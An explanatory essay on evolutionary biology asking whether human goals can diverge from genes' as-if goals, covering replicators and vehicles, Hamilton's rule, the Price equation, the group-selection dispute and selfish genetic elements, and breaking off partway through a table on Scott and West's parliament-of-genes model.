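# Whether human goals can differ from the goals of the genes that build them

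## What it means for genes and for people to have goals

Genes and environment together build every human being. Those genes exist today because they affected earlier bodies in ways that produced more copies of them, and biologists often say that the goal of a gene is to spread. People pursue other things, such as friendship, knowledge, art, and small families or no family. Since the 1970s, biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over whether human goals differ from those of genes. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which has different meanings when applied to a stretch of DNA and to a person.

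Steven Pinker, a psychologist who explains much of the mind as a product of natural selection, has chosen not to have children. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he called himself a "horrible mistake" by Darwinian standards and added that if his genes did not like it, "they can go jump in the lake" (quoted in the Nature Nurture Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*). He knew what selection had favoured his genes for doing, and he did something else. Whether that counts as defying his genes depends on what genes are and in what sense they can have goals.

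### Genes, alleles and fitness

DNA is a long molecule that carries a sequence of four kinds of chemical units called bases. An organism's genome is its complete DNA. A single set of human chromosomes holds about 3.1 billion bases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*. A gene, in the molecular sense, is a stretch of that sequence with a function in the cell. A protein-coding gene specifies the make-up of a protein. Many genes come in different versions, called alleles. A person inherits one copy of most genes from each parent, and the two copies may be the same allele or different ones.

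When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, scientists expected to find 80,000 to 100,000 protein-coding genes. The estimate has since fallen below 20,000, according to a review co-written by Salzberg (2023). Version 50 of GENCODE's human gene catalogue, released in June 2026, lists 19,442 protein-coding genes among 78,733 genes of all kinds (GENCODE, 2026). The scientists who sequenced the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* reported 19,099 genes in 1998, so the number of genes alone cannot explain the difference between a worm's motives and a person's.

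Few human genes determine a behaviour on their own. Some early supporters of the genome project hoped otherwise, and in 1989 Daniel Koshland, then editor of *Science*, held genes responsible even for poverty and homelessness. Researchers have since run thousands of genome-wide association studies, which typically compare single-letter DNA variants in people with a trait and people without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the variants found for complex traits account for a low percentage of their heritability, the share of the differences among people that is associated with genetic differences. Psychiatric disorders and differences in behaviour depend on many genes and on the environment. Even Huntington's disease, which is caused by a mutation in one gene, seems to vary in severity with the sex of the parent who passed on the mutation. Saying that a gene is "for" a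 behaviour is therefore shorthand for saying that carriers of one allele show the behaviour more often than carriers of another, within some range of environments.

Natural selection happens when inherited differences lead some organisms to leave more offspring than others. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations, relative to others. The number of offspring it actually leaves also depends on luck. A swift, healthy deer killed by lightning in its first year had high fitness but left no young.

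### Replicators and vehicles

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators from vehicles. A replicator, as he later defined it, is "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle is something that replicators build and that helps them multiply by interacting with its environment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, a deer is the vehicle, and the genes that tend to make it faster are the replicators.

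The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) sets out two reasons Dawkins gave for not counting an animal such as a deer as a replicator, even though deer produce deer. Sexual reproduction breaks up an animal's combination of genes in every generation, so no offspring is a copy of either parent. And an animal generally cannot pass on changes to its own structure, such as a scar. A good replicator needs longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. In a gene, the sequence is what lasts, because each time the cell copies a DNA molecule, each new molecule keeps only half of the original material. A gene needs elaborate machinery in the cell to copy it, much as a page needs a photocopier.

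This is also where the "selfish" in Dawkins's title comes from. Two alleles that can occupy the same place on a chromosome are strictly rivals, because one's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. Other genes are part of an allele's surroundings, like food or predators, and an allele may spread by working well with them. This kind of selfishness doesn't limit how generous the vehicle can be. Pinker (1997), in *Against Nature*, gives the example of the worker bee, whose barbed sting tears its body apart when it repels an intruder. Genes for barbed stings can still spread, because the worker's death protects the queen, who carries copies of them. Biologists account for such cases with inclusive fitness, which adds to an organism's own reproduction its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness.

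### As-if goals and represented goals

An as-if goal is an outcome that something appears designed to produce because selection favoured it for doing so. A represented goal is an outcome that a mind represents and that guides its choices. Genes have only as-if goals. People have represented goals, but their bodies and habits also have as-if goals, which is why the two kinds get confused.

Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers. The evolutionary, or "ultimate", explanation is that selection favoured this habit because it leads the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. A "proximate" explanation describes what happens inside the bee when it eats the egg. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a biologist may say the bee "wants" the queen's offspring to prosper, as long as this is meant as an ultimate explanation. It would be false as a proximate one,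 because the bee's nervous system is too simple and its routine too rigid for it to want such a thing. On Okasha's account, the bee is responding to hormones.

The outcome a mechanism tracks can also differ from the outcome for which selection favoured it. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they follow the light, but the benefit probably comes from something that varies with light, such as the danger from predators. The plankton don't need to represent predators to get this benefit, and when light and danger stop varying together, they still follow the light.

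Experiments are needed to tell whether an animal represents a goal or just follows a clever routine. Okasha reviews two criteria proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The first is that the animal's action depends on what it currently wants. To test this, researchers train a rat to press a lever for a reward, then use conditioning to make the reward worthless to it. A rat that was pressing from habit will keep pressing, while one that was pressing because it wanted the reward will stop. The second criterion is that the animal learns when a different action starts to produce the reward. Okasha thinks this is too strict, since a creature might act on something like beliefs and desires without working out causes. Some test is necessary because an animal following a simple rule can appear to plan. The hunting spider *Portia* makes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on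 the way, but experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that a sharp line separates real intentions from as-if ones. Okasha grants that Dennett may be right but observes that some cases are still clear. A gene clearly has only as-if intentions, while a couple deciding whether to have a child clearly has real ones.

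Confusing the two kinds of goal leads people to treat the as-if goal of the genes as a person's deepest and most hidden motive. Pinker found this mistake in a book review by the linguist Derek Bickerton, who wrote that adulterers usually try to avoid making babies, while birds that mate outside the pair try to make them. Pinker replied that the birds want sex, not babies, and that selection favoured genes for that desire because sex led to offspring. On his account people are built the same way, with conscious and unconscious goals that concern health, lovers, children and friends.

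### The dispute over treating genes as agents

Dawkins was willing to ask what a selfish gene is "trying to do" as long as he could translate the phrase back into respectable terms. He meant that the genes whose effects we see in the world tend to be those that behaved in ways that increased their numbers. The philosopher Mary Midgley rejected this way of speaking. In *Gene-juggling* (1979), she wrote, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous." Dawkins answered in *In defence of selfish genes* (1981) that he had defined selfishness in a special way, and that a critic may dislike a definition but may not substitute her own and then call the result nonsense. His reply defends the definition, but it does less to keep readers from being misled by the ordinary meaning of the word.

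*Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) quotes the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth, who objected that genes do not want anything and that evolution is a mechanical process of shifting frequencies. It also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who considers thinking in terms of little agents with agendas a trap that is sometimes useful but hard to escape.

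People who defend describing genes as agents with goals argue that it yields predictions. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019) compares it with treating the size of a rabbit population as a complex number to study the population's cycles, though no population size is literally a complex number. Gardner argues that to ask what the best version of a trait would be, a biologist has to specify best for whom and for what, which means naming an agent and a goal. The biologist can do this without believing that the trait has reached its best version. Defenders disagree about what the agent is. Dawkins takes the selfish gene to be all the copies of a bit of DNA, wherever they are, while Gardner takes it to be one physical scrap of DNA in one body, since only a scrap can have come from the mother rather than the father.

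Ågren and Patten think a biologist may ask, "If I were this gene, what would I do to get myself transmitted?", but must then build a mathematical model to check the answer. They call this licensed anthropomorphizing. Their example of the X chromosome shows that a biologist can use the question to identify a selection pressure correctly and still be wrong about its effect. Females have two X chromosomes and males one, so an X chromosome spends two thirds of its time in female bodies. A biologist who treats it as an agent would therefore expect its genes to evolve effects that favour females. Patten wrote down the genotypes and their fitnesses and found instead that alleles that helped males at the expense of females invaded a population more easily. Frank and Patten later traced this result to the assumption that a male's single copy has as much effect as a female's two. Without that assumption,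 the bias can shift back towards females.

Treating genes as if they had goals can also suggest conflicts that hardly exist. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, carry genes that usually only one parent transmits. The reasoning that correctly predicts conflict between mitochondrial genes and genes in the nucleus predicts the same for chloroplast genes, but Ågren and Patten concede that such conflicts seem to be extremely rare.

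Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for which biological things are candidates for having goals. A thing is a candidate if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms pass, and so do many cells. A human gene fails because on its own it generally lacks the site at which copying starts, and the cell may break it down outside the nucleus. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that encode the enzymes for their own copying, pass. Bourrat and Barron still allow talk of ordinary genes having goals as a shorthand, just as a physiologist says the heart is for pumping blood. They warn that people come to take such shorthand literally, and that it can hide what is going on. For example, biologists once held that worker bees exist to serve the queen,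 and so missed how far the workers collectively control her.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Gardner does not claim that genes have wishes, and Bourrat and Barron do not deny that pretending they do can help. The as-if sense is enough for a comparison with human goals, because it identifies an effect that one can look for, namely whether a person's conduct tended to spread copies of the genes in question. It cannot support the picture of Pinker disobeying an order, because nobody gave him one.

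### Four questions

Okasha adds a requirement that bears on talk of "the genes' goal" in the singular. Treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits have evolved to serve one overall end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his earlier book on the subject explains that organisms meet this condition more readily than genes or groups do. But organisms do not always meet it, because the genes in one body can gain from different outcomes. Ågren and Clark (2018) observe in *Selfish genetic elements* that thinking of evolution as a struggle between replicators made this easier to see.

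So the question whether human goals can differ from genetic ones contains at least four:

1. Do the genes in one body share a goal?
2. Does the person represent that goal?
3. Does the person's behaviour serve it?
4. Do the genes alone explain the person's goals?

Whether genes share a goal is a question for genetics, where "goal" means only that genes act as if they had one. Whether a person represents that goal is a question for psychology, and knowing about the goal is not enough. Pinker can describe the spread of his genes, but the prospect does not steer his choices. Whether behaviour serves the goal is determined by counting descendants and relatives, whatever anyone intended. The question of explanation is partly philosophical because it includes whether a whole person can have emergent goals, which none of the parts has and which depend on how the parts are organised.

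A person's behaviour can serve the as-if goal of his genes whether or not he has that goal in mind. Pinker mentions a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen as one of the rare people who do strive to spread their genes. If Pinker is right about the motive, the doctor represented his genes' goal and his behaviour served it. But he could form that aim only because he had learned about heredity, and no genome provides that knowledge. A devoted father who has never heard of genes also spreads his, though he is thinking only of his child.

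## How selection among genes produces organisms that seem to pursue fitness

A population geneticist can describe natural selection as a change in how common an allele is. An allele that makes up 10 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population may make up 11 per cent in the next generation. This description doesn't involve any purpose, yet many successive changes of this kind have produced animals whose eyes, guts and habits look designed for staying alive and breeding.

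Selection among genes produces apparent purpose through the genes' effects on the body. One allele may thicken a hare's coat and another may sharpen its hearing. These effects have little in common, but each allele tends to spread only if hares that carry it leave more young than hares that don't. After thousands of generations, most of the accumulated traits raise the same quantity, so the hare seems to have one overriding aim. That quantity is close to the hare's own number of offspring, but it also depends on how the hare affects the number of offspring its relatives have.

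### Hamilton's rule for a full sibling

Some animals have fewer young than they could because they help others to breed. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that an allele behind such behaviour can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between the two.

Suppose a new, rare allele causes its carrier to help one full sibling, so that the carrier has *c* fewer offspring and the sibling has *b* more. The carrier has a single copy and passes it to half of its offspring on average, so the allele loses *c*/2 copies through the carrier. The carrier inherited its copy from one parent, who passes it to half of their offspring on average, so the sibling has a one in two chance of carrying it too. A sibling that carries the allele also passes it to half of its offspring, so the expected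 gain through the sibling is *b* × ½ × ½, or *b*/4 copies. The allele spreads when *b*/4 is greater than *c*/2, or equivalently when *b*/2 is greater than *c*.

Suppose 100 carriers of the allele each give up one offspring to help a sibling. The allele loses 50 copies, because half of those offspring would have inherited it. If each sibling gains three offspring, 150 of the 300 extra young have a parent with the allele, and 75 inherit it, for a net gain of 25 copies. If each sibling gains only one and a half offspring, the allele gains 37.5 copies, fewer than the 50 it loses. It breaks even when each sibling gains two.

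The calculation is simplest for a rare allele because strangers almost never carry it. When an allele is common, many strangers carry it too, but help given at random benefits the allele and its rivals in proportion to their present numbers, so their shares don't change. Only the excess over chance matters, and for full siblings the excess is still one half. Hamilton gave this value as one for clones, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins. An allele that makes an animal give up one offspring to help a cousin therefore spreads only if the cousin gains more than eight.

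Inclusive fitness applies the same accounting to everything an organism does. Hamilton's method starts with the organism's own offspring and removes the gains and losses due to its social surroundings. It then adds the organism's effects on its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. Biologists often forget to remove the gains and losses. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, use an example from the biologist Alan Grafen to show the resulting error. An animal with the helping allele tends to have siblings with the allele, so on average it receives help worth *b*/2. A biologist who counts both the help it receives and the help it gives will calculate a net benefit of *b* − *c* instead of *b*/2 − *c*. If *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 1, the mistaken result is positive even though the allele is losing copies.

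Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which does not strip out the offspring an individual owes to help from others. They argued that stripping leads to absurd results. A termite queen cannot breed without workers, so on their reading none of her offspring would count towards her inclusive fitness, and selection could never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West reply that Hamilton meant to remove only the effects peculiar to an individual's surroundings, and to keep the social conditions that are average for the population. A queen who changed places with a worker would lose her *f* offspring and gain only *r* × *f* through the worker's, so she does better as a queen. Without stripping, the same offspring can be counted twice, once for the parent and once for the helper. Fromhage and Jennions correct for this by asking what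 would have happened if only the helper had acted differently. Wild and West find that the corrected version gives the same predictions as inclusive fitness, which leaves little reason to switch.

### The Price equation

George Price had been a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory in London. In 1970 he published an equation for the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

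Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait, such as height or readiness to help, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average. A parent's relative fitness, *w*, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so *w* averages one across the population. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when parents with higher values leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by each parent's relative fitness. It is zero when offspring match their parents on average.

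The equation follows from these definitions alone. The offspring's average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), because each parent counts in proportion to its contribution. Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*). Since *w* averages one, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*. Price showed that this covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. Selection therefore needs variation in the trait and an association between the trait and fitness.

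A small example shows how the selection term divides into a part between groups and a part within them. Sixteen animals that reproduce asexually live in eight pairs. Eight are helpers (*z* = 1) and eight are not (*z* = 0). Three pairs consist of two helpers, three of two non-helpers, and two are mixed. An animal that neither gives nor receives help leaves one offspring. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by one and increases its partner's by three. Helpers paired with each other therefore leave three offspring each, and non-helpers paired with each other leave one each. In a mixed pair, the helper leaves none and its partner leaves four. The next generation has 32 animals, of which 18 are helpers, so their share has risen from 50 to 56.25 per cent.

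A helper paired with a non-helper leaves fewer offspring than its partner. Helpers spread anyway because pairs with more helpers leave more offspring. The between-group part is the covariance between a pair's average fitness and its share of helpers, which is +0.1875. The within-group part is the covariance of fitness and helping inside each pair, averaged over the eight pairs, which is −0.125. Their sum is +0.0625, the rise of 6.25 percentage points. If help gave the partner only one and a half extra offspring, the loss within pairs would outweigh the gain between them.

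| Offspring the partner gains (*b*) | Helpers' share, before and after | Between pairs | Within pairs | Total change | *rb* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% → 56.25% | +0.1875 | −0.125 | +0.0625 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | 50% → 45% | +0.075 | −0.125 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The last column comes from Hamilton's rule. Six of the eight helpers have a helper for a partner, but only two of the eight non-helpers do. The relatedness in the population, *r*, is the difference between three quarters and one quarter, which is one half, the same as between full siblings. The total change in each row is *rb* − *c* multiplied by the variance of the trait, 0.25, and divided by the average number of offspring.

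### The dispute over group selection

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained a trait by its benefit to the species, without asking how it could spread if it harmed the individuals that had it. Theorists who did ask developed two explanations of altruism. One was kin selection, in which altruism spreads because it benefits relatives who carry the same alleles. The other was group selection, in which groups with more altruists do better than groups with fewer. Theorists argued for decades over which mattered more.

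Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, holds that kin selectionists and group selectionists were arguing over almost nothing. Both start from the same covariance between a trait and fitness. Kin selectionists use regression to divide it into the effect of an animal's behaviour on its own fitness and the effect of its partners' behaviour, multiplied by relatedness. Group selectionists, who now often speak of multi-level selection, divide it into parts between and within groups. The total is the same, as it is in each row of the table. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept this equivalence, though the number who dissent has grown. Both approaches also require helpers to meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. If the sixteen animals paired at random, there would be four mixed pairs on average instead of two. Relatedness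 would then be zero, and the helpers' share would fall to 37.5 per cent even with the larger benefit.

The psychologist John Tooby took a similar view in an online exchange about Pinker's essay against group selection. In *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, Tooby (2012) gave the example of people who hunt together. One biologist attributes the habit to individual selection, because each hunter eats better. Another attributes it to group selection, because groups that cooperate get the meat. Tooby thought that if both describe the hunters' minds and the hunt correctly, their explanations differ only in name. But he also complained that talking about levels sorts selection pressures into a neat hierarchy when they cut across one another.

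The economist Matthijs van Veelen rejects the equivalence in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020). He points out that helpers can end up together for reasons other than common descent, and that calling this kin selection stretches the word "kin". His mathematical objection is that Hamilton's rule predicts correctly only when the effects of helping add together. Suppose that animals pair at random, that cooperating costs an animal one offspring, and that each partner gains three if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. Cooperation spreads once cooperators make up more than a third of the population, because their average gain then exceeds the cost. Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation never spreads, because random pairing makes relatedness zero, and zero times the benefit is less than the cost of one.

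Defenders of the rule can redefine *b* and *c* as the slopes of the straight lines that best fit the data. The rule then always gives the correct direction of change, but *b* and *c* become hard to interpret. In the same example, the "cost" of cooperating is 0.7 when 10% of the population cooperates and −0.8 when 60% does, even though the behaviour has the same consequences for any given pair in both cases. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that even a rule with no term for the partner gives the correct direction if it is fitted this way, so being correct in every case is no reason to prefer Hamilton's version. He derives a family of rules and recommends choosing the one that matches how fitness depends on behaviour. For the example, this is a rule the biologist David Queller proposed in 1985, which has a separate term for the benefit that arises only when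 both partners cooperate.

In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on this work, Allen (2025) adds that the regression method cannot predict the outcome of selection, because the biologist must know the change before fitting the lines. The same is true of van Veelen's version. In an earlier paper, van Veelen and colleagues compared Price's equation with the footballer's joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. In his view, the equation defines selection, and biologists need other models to predict its effects.

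Gardner's equivalence holds for the total change, and van Veelen's criticism concerns what the parts mean. Neither position supports the idea that animals evolve to serve their species, since in both a trait's spread depends on who helps whom and how that affects reproduction. The dispute does affect how easily we can say what an organism seems to be pursuing. "Its inclusive fitness" is a clear answer when the effects of behaviour are additive, but otherwise the answer may depend on what others are doing.

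### How cells became parts of bodies

In the exchange about Pinker's essay, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew observed that a body is already a group. Variants at hundreds or perhaps thousands of places in the genome affect the shape of the human pelvis, which anthropologists explain by how it helps a person walk. Boyd and Mathew wrote that, at the level of genes, this is group function. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when things that once reproduced on their own come to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes in this way, and free-living bacteria became the mitochondria in our cells.

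The ancestors of animals were single cells that each reproduced by dividing. In the simplest route to a body, the daughter cells stay attached after division. They are clones, so their relatedness is one and Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. A cell can give up reproduction altogether if its sister cells gain more than it loses. Some cells can then specialise in moving or feeding while others, the germline, produce the next generation. As cells specialise, they lose the ability to live alone. Stencel (2026), in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, describes the result as a common interest by necessity. A cat's nerve cell cannot live on its own, and other cats' skin and immune systems would keep it out. It leaves no descendants in the next generation of cats, but copies of its genes reach that generation through the cat's eggs or sperm.

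An animal's life usually begins with one cell, the fertilised egg, which renews the common interest of the body's cells in every generation. As the body grows, mutations make its cells gradually diverge. If a new body formed from several cells of an old one, different lineages could persist and compete inside it. When a body grows from a single cell, a mutation from an earlier generation is either in all of its cells or in none. In Price's terms, most of the variation then lies between bodies and hardly any within them, so selection acts mainly on how well whole bodies survive and reproduce.

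The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lacks the protection of starting each body from a single cell. Its cells live alone in the soil until food runs out, and then thousands of them crawl together to form a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die. Because the cells come from different places, unrelated lineages can end up in one stalk, and some lineages contribute more than their share to the spores. Cancer is a similar failure in a body that began as one cell. A mutant lineage multiplies and harms the rest of the body, but it normally dies with the patient, so selection cannot keep improving it in the next generation.

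The cells of a body are alike because they descend from a single cell, but the two alleles of each gene, one from each parent, can still compete. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one allele from every pair into each egg or sperm. It is fair when both alleles have the same chance of getting in. Harming its partner then does not help an allele spread, and the main way left for it to multiply is to help the body, or the body's relatives, have more young. The same is true of every other allele in the body. Fair meiosis also keeps the transmission term of the Price equation at zero on average, and van Veelen assumes fair meiosis when he applies the equation to models of sexual populations.

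Okasha lists fair meiosis among the mechanisms that suppress conflict inside organisms. Others are inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent and programmed cell death. These mechanisms evolved, and they sometimes fail, as when a selfish genetic element gets into more than half of the sperm.

### Grafen's theorems and Okasha's reservations

Biologists who study behaviour usually assume that an animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. In his formal Darwinism project, Grafen has tried to show when population genetics justifies this assumption. He describes an organism as an agent that chooses from a set of possible phenotypes (bodies and behaviours) to maximise some quantity, which for social behaviour is inclusive fitness. He then proves links between this imaginary choice and the Price equation.

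Every organism has the best phenotype open to it exactly when selection is not expected to change the frequency of any allele and no possible mutant could spread. When some organisms do better than others, the expected change in each allele's frequency equals the covariance between carrying the allele and how well an organism does.

The proofs assume fair meiosis, no distortion from mutation, and that a mutant could produce any phenotype in the set. The result for inclusive fitness also assumes that the effects of social behaviour are additive. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, extends Grafen's treatment of the Price equation to changing environments and to populations with different classes of individual. It does not give explicit results on maximisation, which had required further genetic assumptions.

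Grafen does not prove that a population will ever reach the state in which everyone has the best phenotype. The sickle-cell allele shows why it may not. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Suppose that where malaria is common, fitness is 10 per cent lower in people with no copy than in people with one, and 80 per cent lower in people with two. Selection then holds the allele at a frequency of about 11 per cent. Because fair meiosis keeps reshuffling the alleles, only about a fifth of children are born with the best combination, a single copy. This is consistent with Grafen's theorem, because a mutant that gave everyone the protection without the disease would spread, though such a mutant may never appear.

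Okasha and the philosopher Cédric Paternotte have objected along these lines. They argue that Grafen's links between selection and optimality hold even when genetic or developmental constraints prevent organisms from becoming well adapted, so the links cannot justify the working assumption that selection will make behaviour adaptive. Grafen has since conceded part of the point. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that no one has shown that inclusive fitness is maximised in a fully general model, and that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that biologists could hardly do without.

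Wild and West explain why biologists don't switch to one of the other quantities. Selection can make organisms look as if they were maximising a quantity only if it favours genes that increase that quantity and the organism has full control over it. An animal doesn't have full control over its number of offspring when that number depends partly on whether its neighbours help.

Even then, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends understanding "maximising" as using a strategy that no rare mutant can beat once everyone else has adopted it. In a model that Wild and West use, young animals either stay where they were born or leave for another site and risk dying on the way. Those who leave make room for the siblings who stay. In the simplest case, with one asexual parent at each site and a journey that kills half of those who leave, their formula balances when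 two thirds of the young leave. If fewer left, a mutant with a stronger tendency to leave would spread, and if more left, a mutant with a weaker tendency would. The young animals seem to weigh their own survival against their siblings' prospects, but the best tendency for any one of them depends on what the rest of the population does.

Okasha's other reservation concerns an organism's unity of purpose, which a parasite can disrupt. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant, but the climb serves the fluke, so a biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would misunderstand why it climbs.

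Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that lack it. The gene could spread, while selection would favor genes elsewhere in the mouse's genome that suppress it. Biologists could explain the killing by evolution but not by anything the mouse is trying to achieve, since it leaves her with fewer young. Okasha thinks such conflict within an organism is uncommon enough for biologists to go on treating most organisms as agents. He draws no conclusion from this about whether human minds are unified.

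### What selection leaves open about the mind

An organism can act as if it had a single goal without having any goal in mind. In the Price equation, *z* can stand for the size of a stag's antlers or an animal's readiness to help. Calculating the change in the trait's average value requires only the trait values of parents and offspring and the number of offspring each parent has, not knowledge of what produces the trait.

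Two alleles could each lead a young bird to feed its siblings, one by giving it an urge to feed whatever begs in its nest, the other by giving it an understanding of relatedness and a wish to spread its genes. If both birds feed the same chicks equally well, with the same loss to their own reproduction, then *b*, *r* and *c* are the same for both alleles, so the alleles spread at the same rate. Their rates would differ if a cuckoo laid an egg in the nest, since only the bird with the urge would be sure to feed the cuckoo chick, or if one kind of brain took more food to grow. Selection acts on minds only through such differences in how animals behave and what resources their brains need. The urge to feed whatever begs is a proxy motive, and where cuckoos are rare, it gets siblings fed without the bird having any idea of fitness.

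## When the genes in one body disagree

When a young bird feeds its siblings, almost all of its genes can benefit together, because fair meiosis gives each allele the same chance of being in a sibling. But a few stretches of DNA have a better chance of being passed on than the rest of the genome, or are passed on differently. A selfish genetic element increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same body, and it can spread even if the animal has fewer young as a result. The phrase "the goal of the genes" is misleading in these cases because the genes don't all benefit from the same outcome.

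Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, treat each gene as an agent that maximises its own inclusive fitness, and say that genes conflict when their inclusive-fitness interests differ. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* notes that "internal conflict" lacks a clear general definition. Gardner and Ubeda's definition is enough here because it only requires genes to act as if they had goals.

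### The main kinds of selfish genetic element

In 1928 the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson reported an X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila obscura* that got into more than its share of offspring. As a result, females came to outnumber males, and Gershenson saw that the chromosome might drive a population extinct. In a related species, males that carry such an X father only daughters. Ågren and Clark class these chromosomes as segregation distorters, elements that get into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm. The best-studied distorter, found in *Drosophila melanogaster*, kills sperm that carry a sensitive version of a particular stretch of DNA.

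Other elements multiply by copying themselves within the genome. A homing endonuclease is an enzyme that cuts a chromosome at the spot where its own gene is missing. The cell repairs the cut using the partner chromosome as a template, which copies the gene across, so an animal that inherited one copy now has two. Transposable elements, which Barbara McClintock discovered in maize in the 1940s, move or copy themselves to new places. They make up 30 to 80 per cent of the genome in many animals and plants. Most insertions do little harm, but some disrupt important genes, and researchers have linked them to cancer and haemophilia.

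About 15 per cent of species with complex cells carry B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that the organism can do without. The Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote in 1945 that they "need only be useful to themselves". In one grasshopper species, they are associated with lower egg production.

Mitochondria have their own genes, which usually pass only through the mother, so in flowering plants they are usually inherited through seeds and not pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant making pollen can therefore spread if the plant puts the saved resources into seeds. Genes in the nucleus are inherited through both, and many species have evolved nuclear "restorer" alleles that bring the pollen back. Because mitochondria usually pass only through females, natural selection also does little to remove mitochondrial mutations that harm only males. In the seventeenth century, one of the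 *filles du roi*, women who sailed from France to settle in Quebec, brought a mitochondrial mutation that causes an eye disease found mostly in men. It spread among her many descendants.

All of these elements do best where organisms reproduce sexually and mate with non-relatives. An element in an asexual lineage can't spread beyond the lineage it harms, and lineages without it tend to outcompete that one.

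Selfish genetic elements differ in how much they affect what an organism appears to pursue. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, separate elements that distort transmission from elements that distort traits. The sperm-killer in *Drosophila melanogaster* distorts transmission. It gains by destroying rival sperm and would gain nothing from changing how the fly feeds or courts. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen distorts a trait, and it gains from that change in the plant. If selfish elements gave organisms confused purposes, they would mostly do so by distorting traits.

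### Leigh's parliament and Scott and West's model

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh gave a reason to expect little confusion. A selfish element lowers the fitness of most other genes in the body, so selection favours any mutation in those genes that suppresses it. Because the other genes are far more numerous, such a mutation is likely to arise. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority gets its way. He later called the genes that gain from a given distortion a "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth".

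Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned the comparison into a model. They start with a population in which everyone has the trait value that is best for individual fitness. Then a distorter appears, an allele that shifts the trait away from that value by an amount *k*. It has two effects:

- A transmission advantage, *t*. A carrier with one copy passes it to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of one half.
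- A fitness cost, *c*<sub>trait</sub>, which is the proportion of offspring that the carrier loses because its trait is off the best value.

Both grow with *k*. A rare distorter spreads if the extra offspring that inherit it outnumber those it loses, which happens when *t*(1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>) > *c*<sub>trait</sub>. If nothing stops it, it spreads until everyone has it.

A suppressor then appears, an allele elsewhere in the genome that switches the distorter off. Its carriers lose a fraction *c*<sub>sup</sub> of their offspring, for example because the suppressor uses energy or makes mistakes. Once everyone has the distorter, individuals without the suppressor lose a fraction *c*<sub>trait</sub> instead, so the suppressor spreads when *c*<sub>sup</sub> < *c*<sub>trait</sub>.

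In one example, Scott and West set *c*<sub>sup</sub> at 0.15, *t* at 0.87*k* and *c*<sub>trait</sub> at 0.9*k*<sup>1.5</sup>. These values give opposite results for a weak distorter and one twice as strong.

| | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission advantage, *t* | 0.174 | 0.348 |
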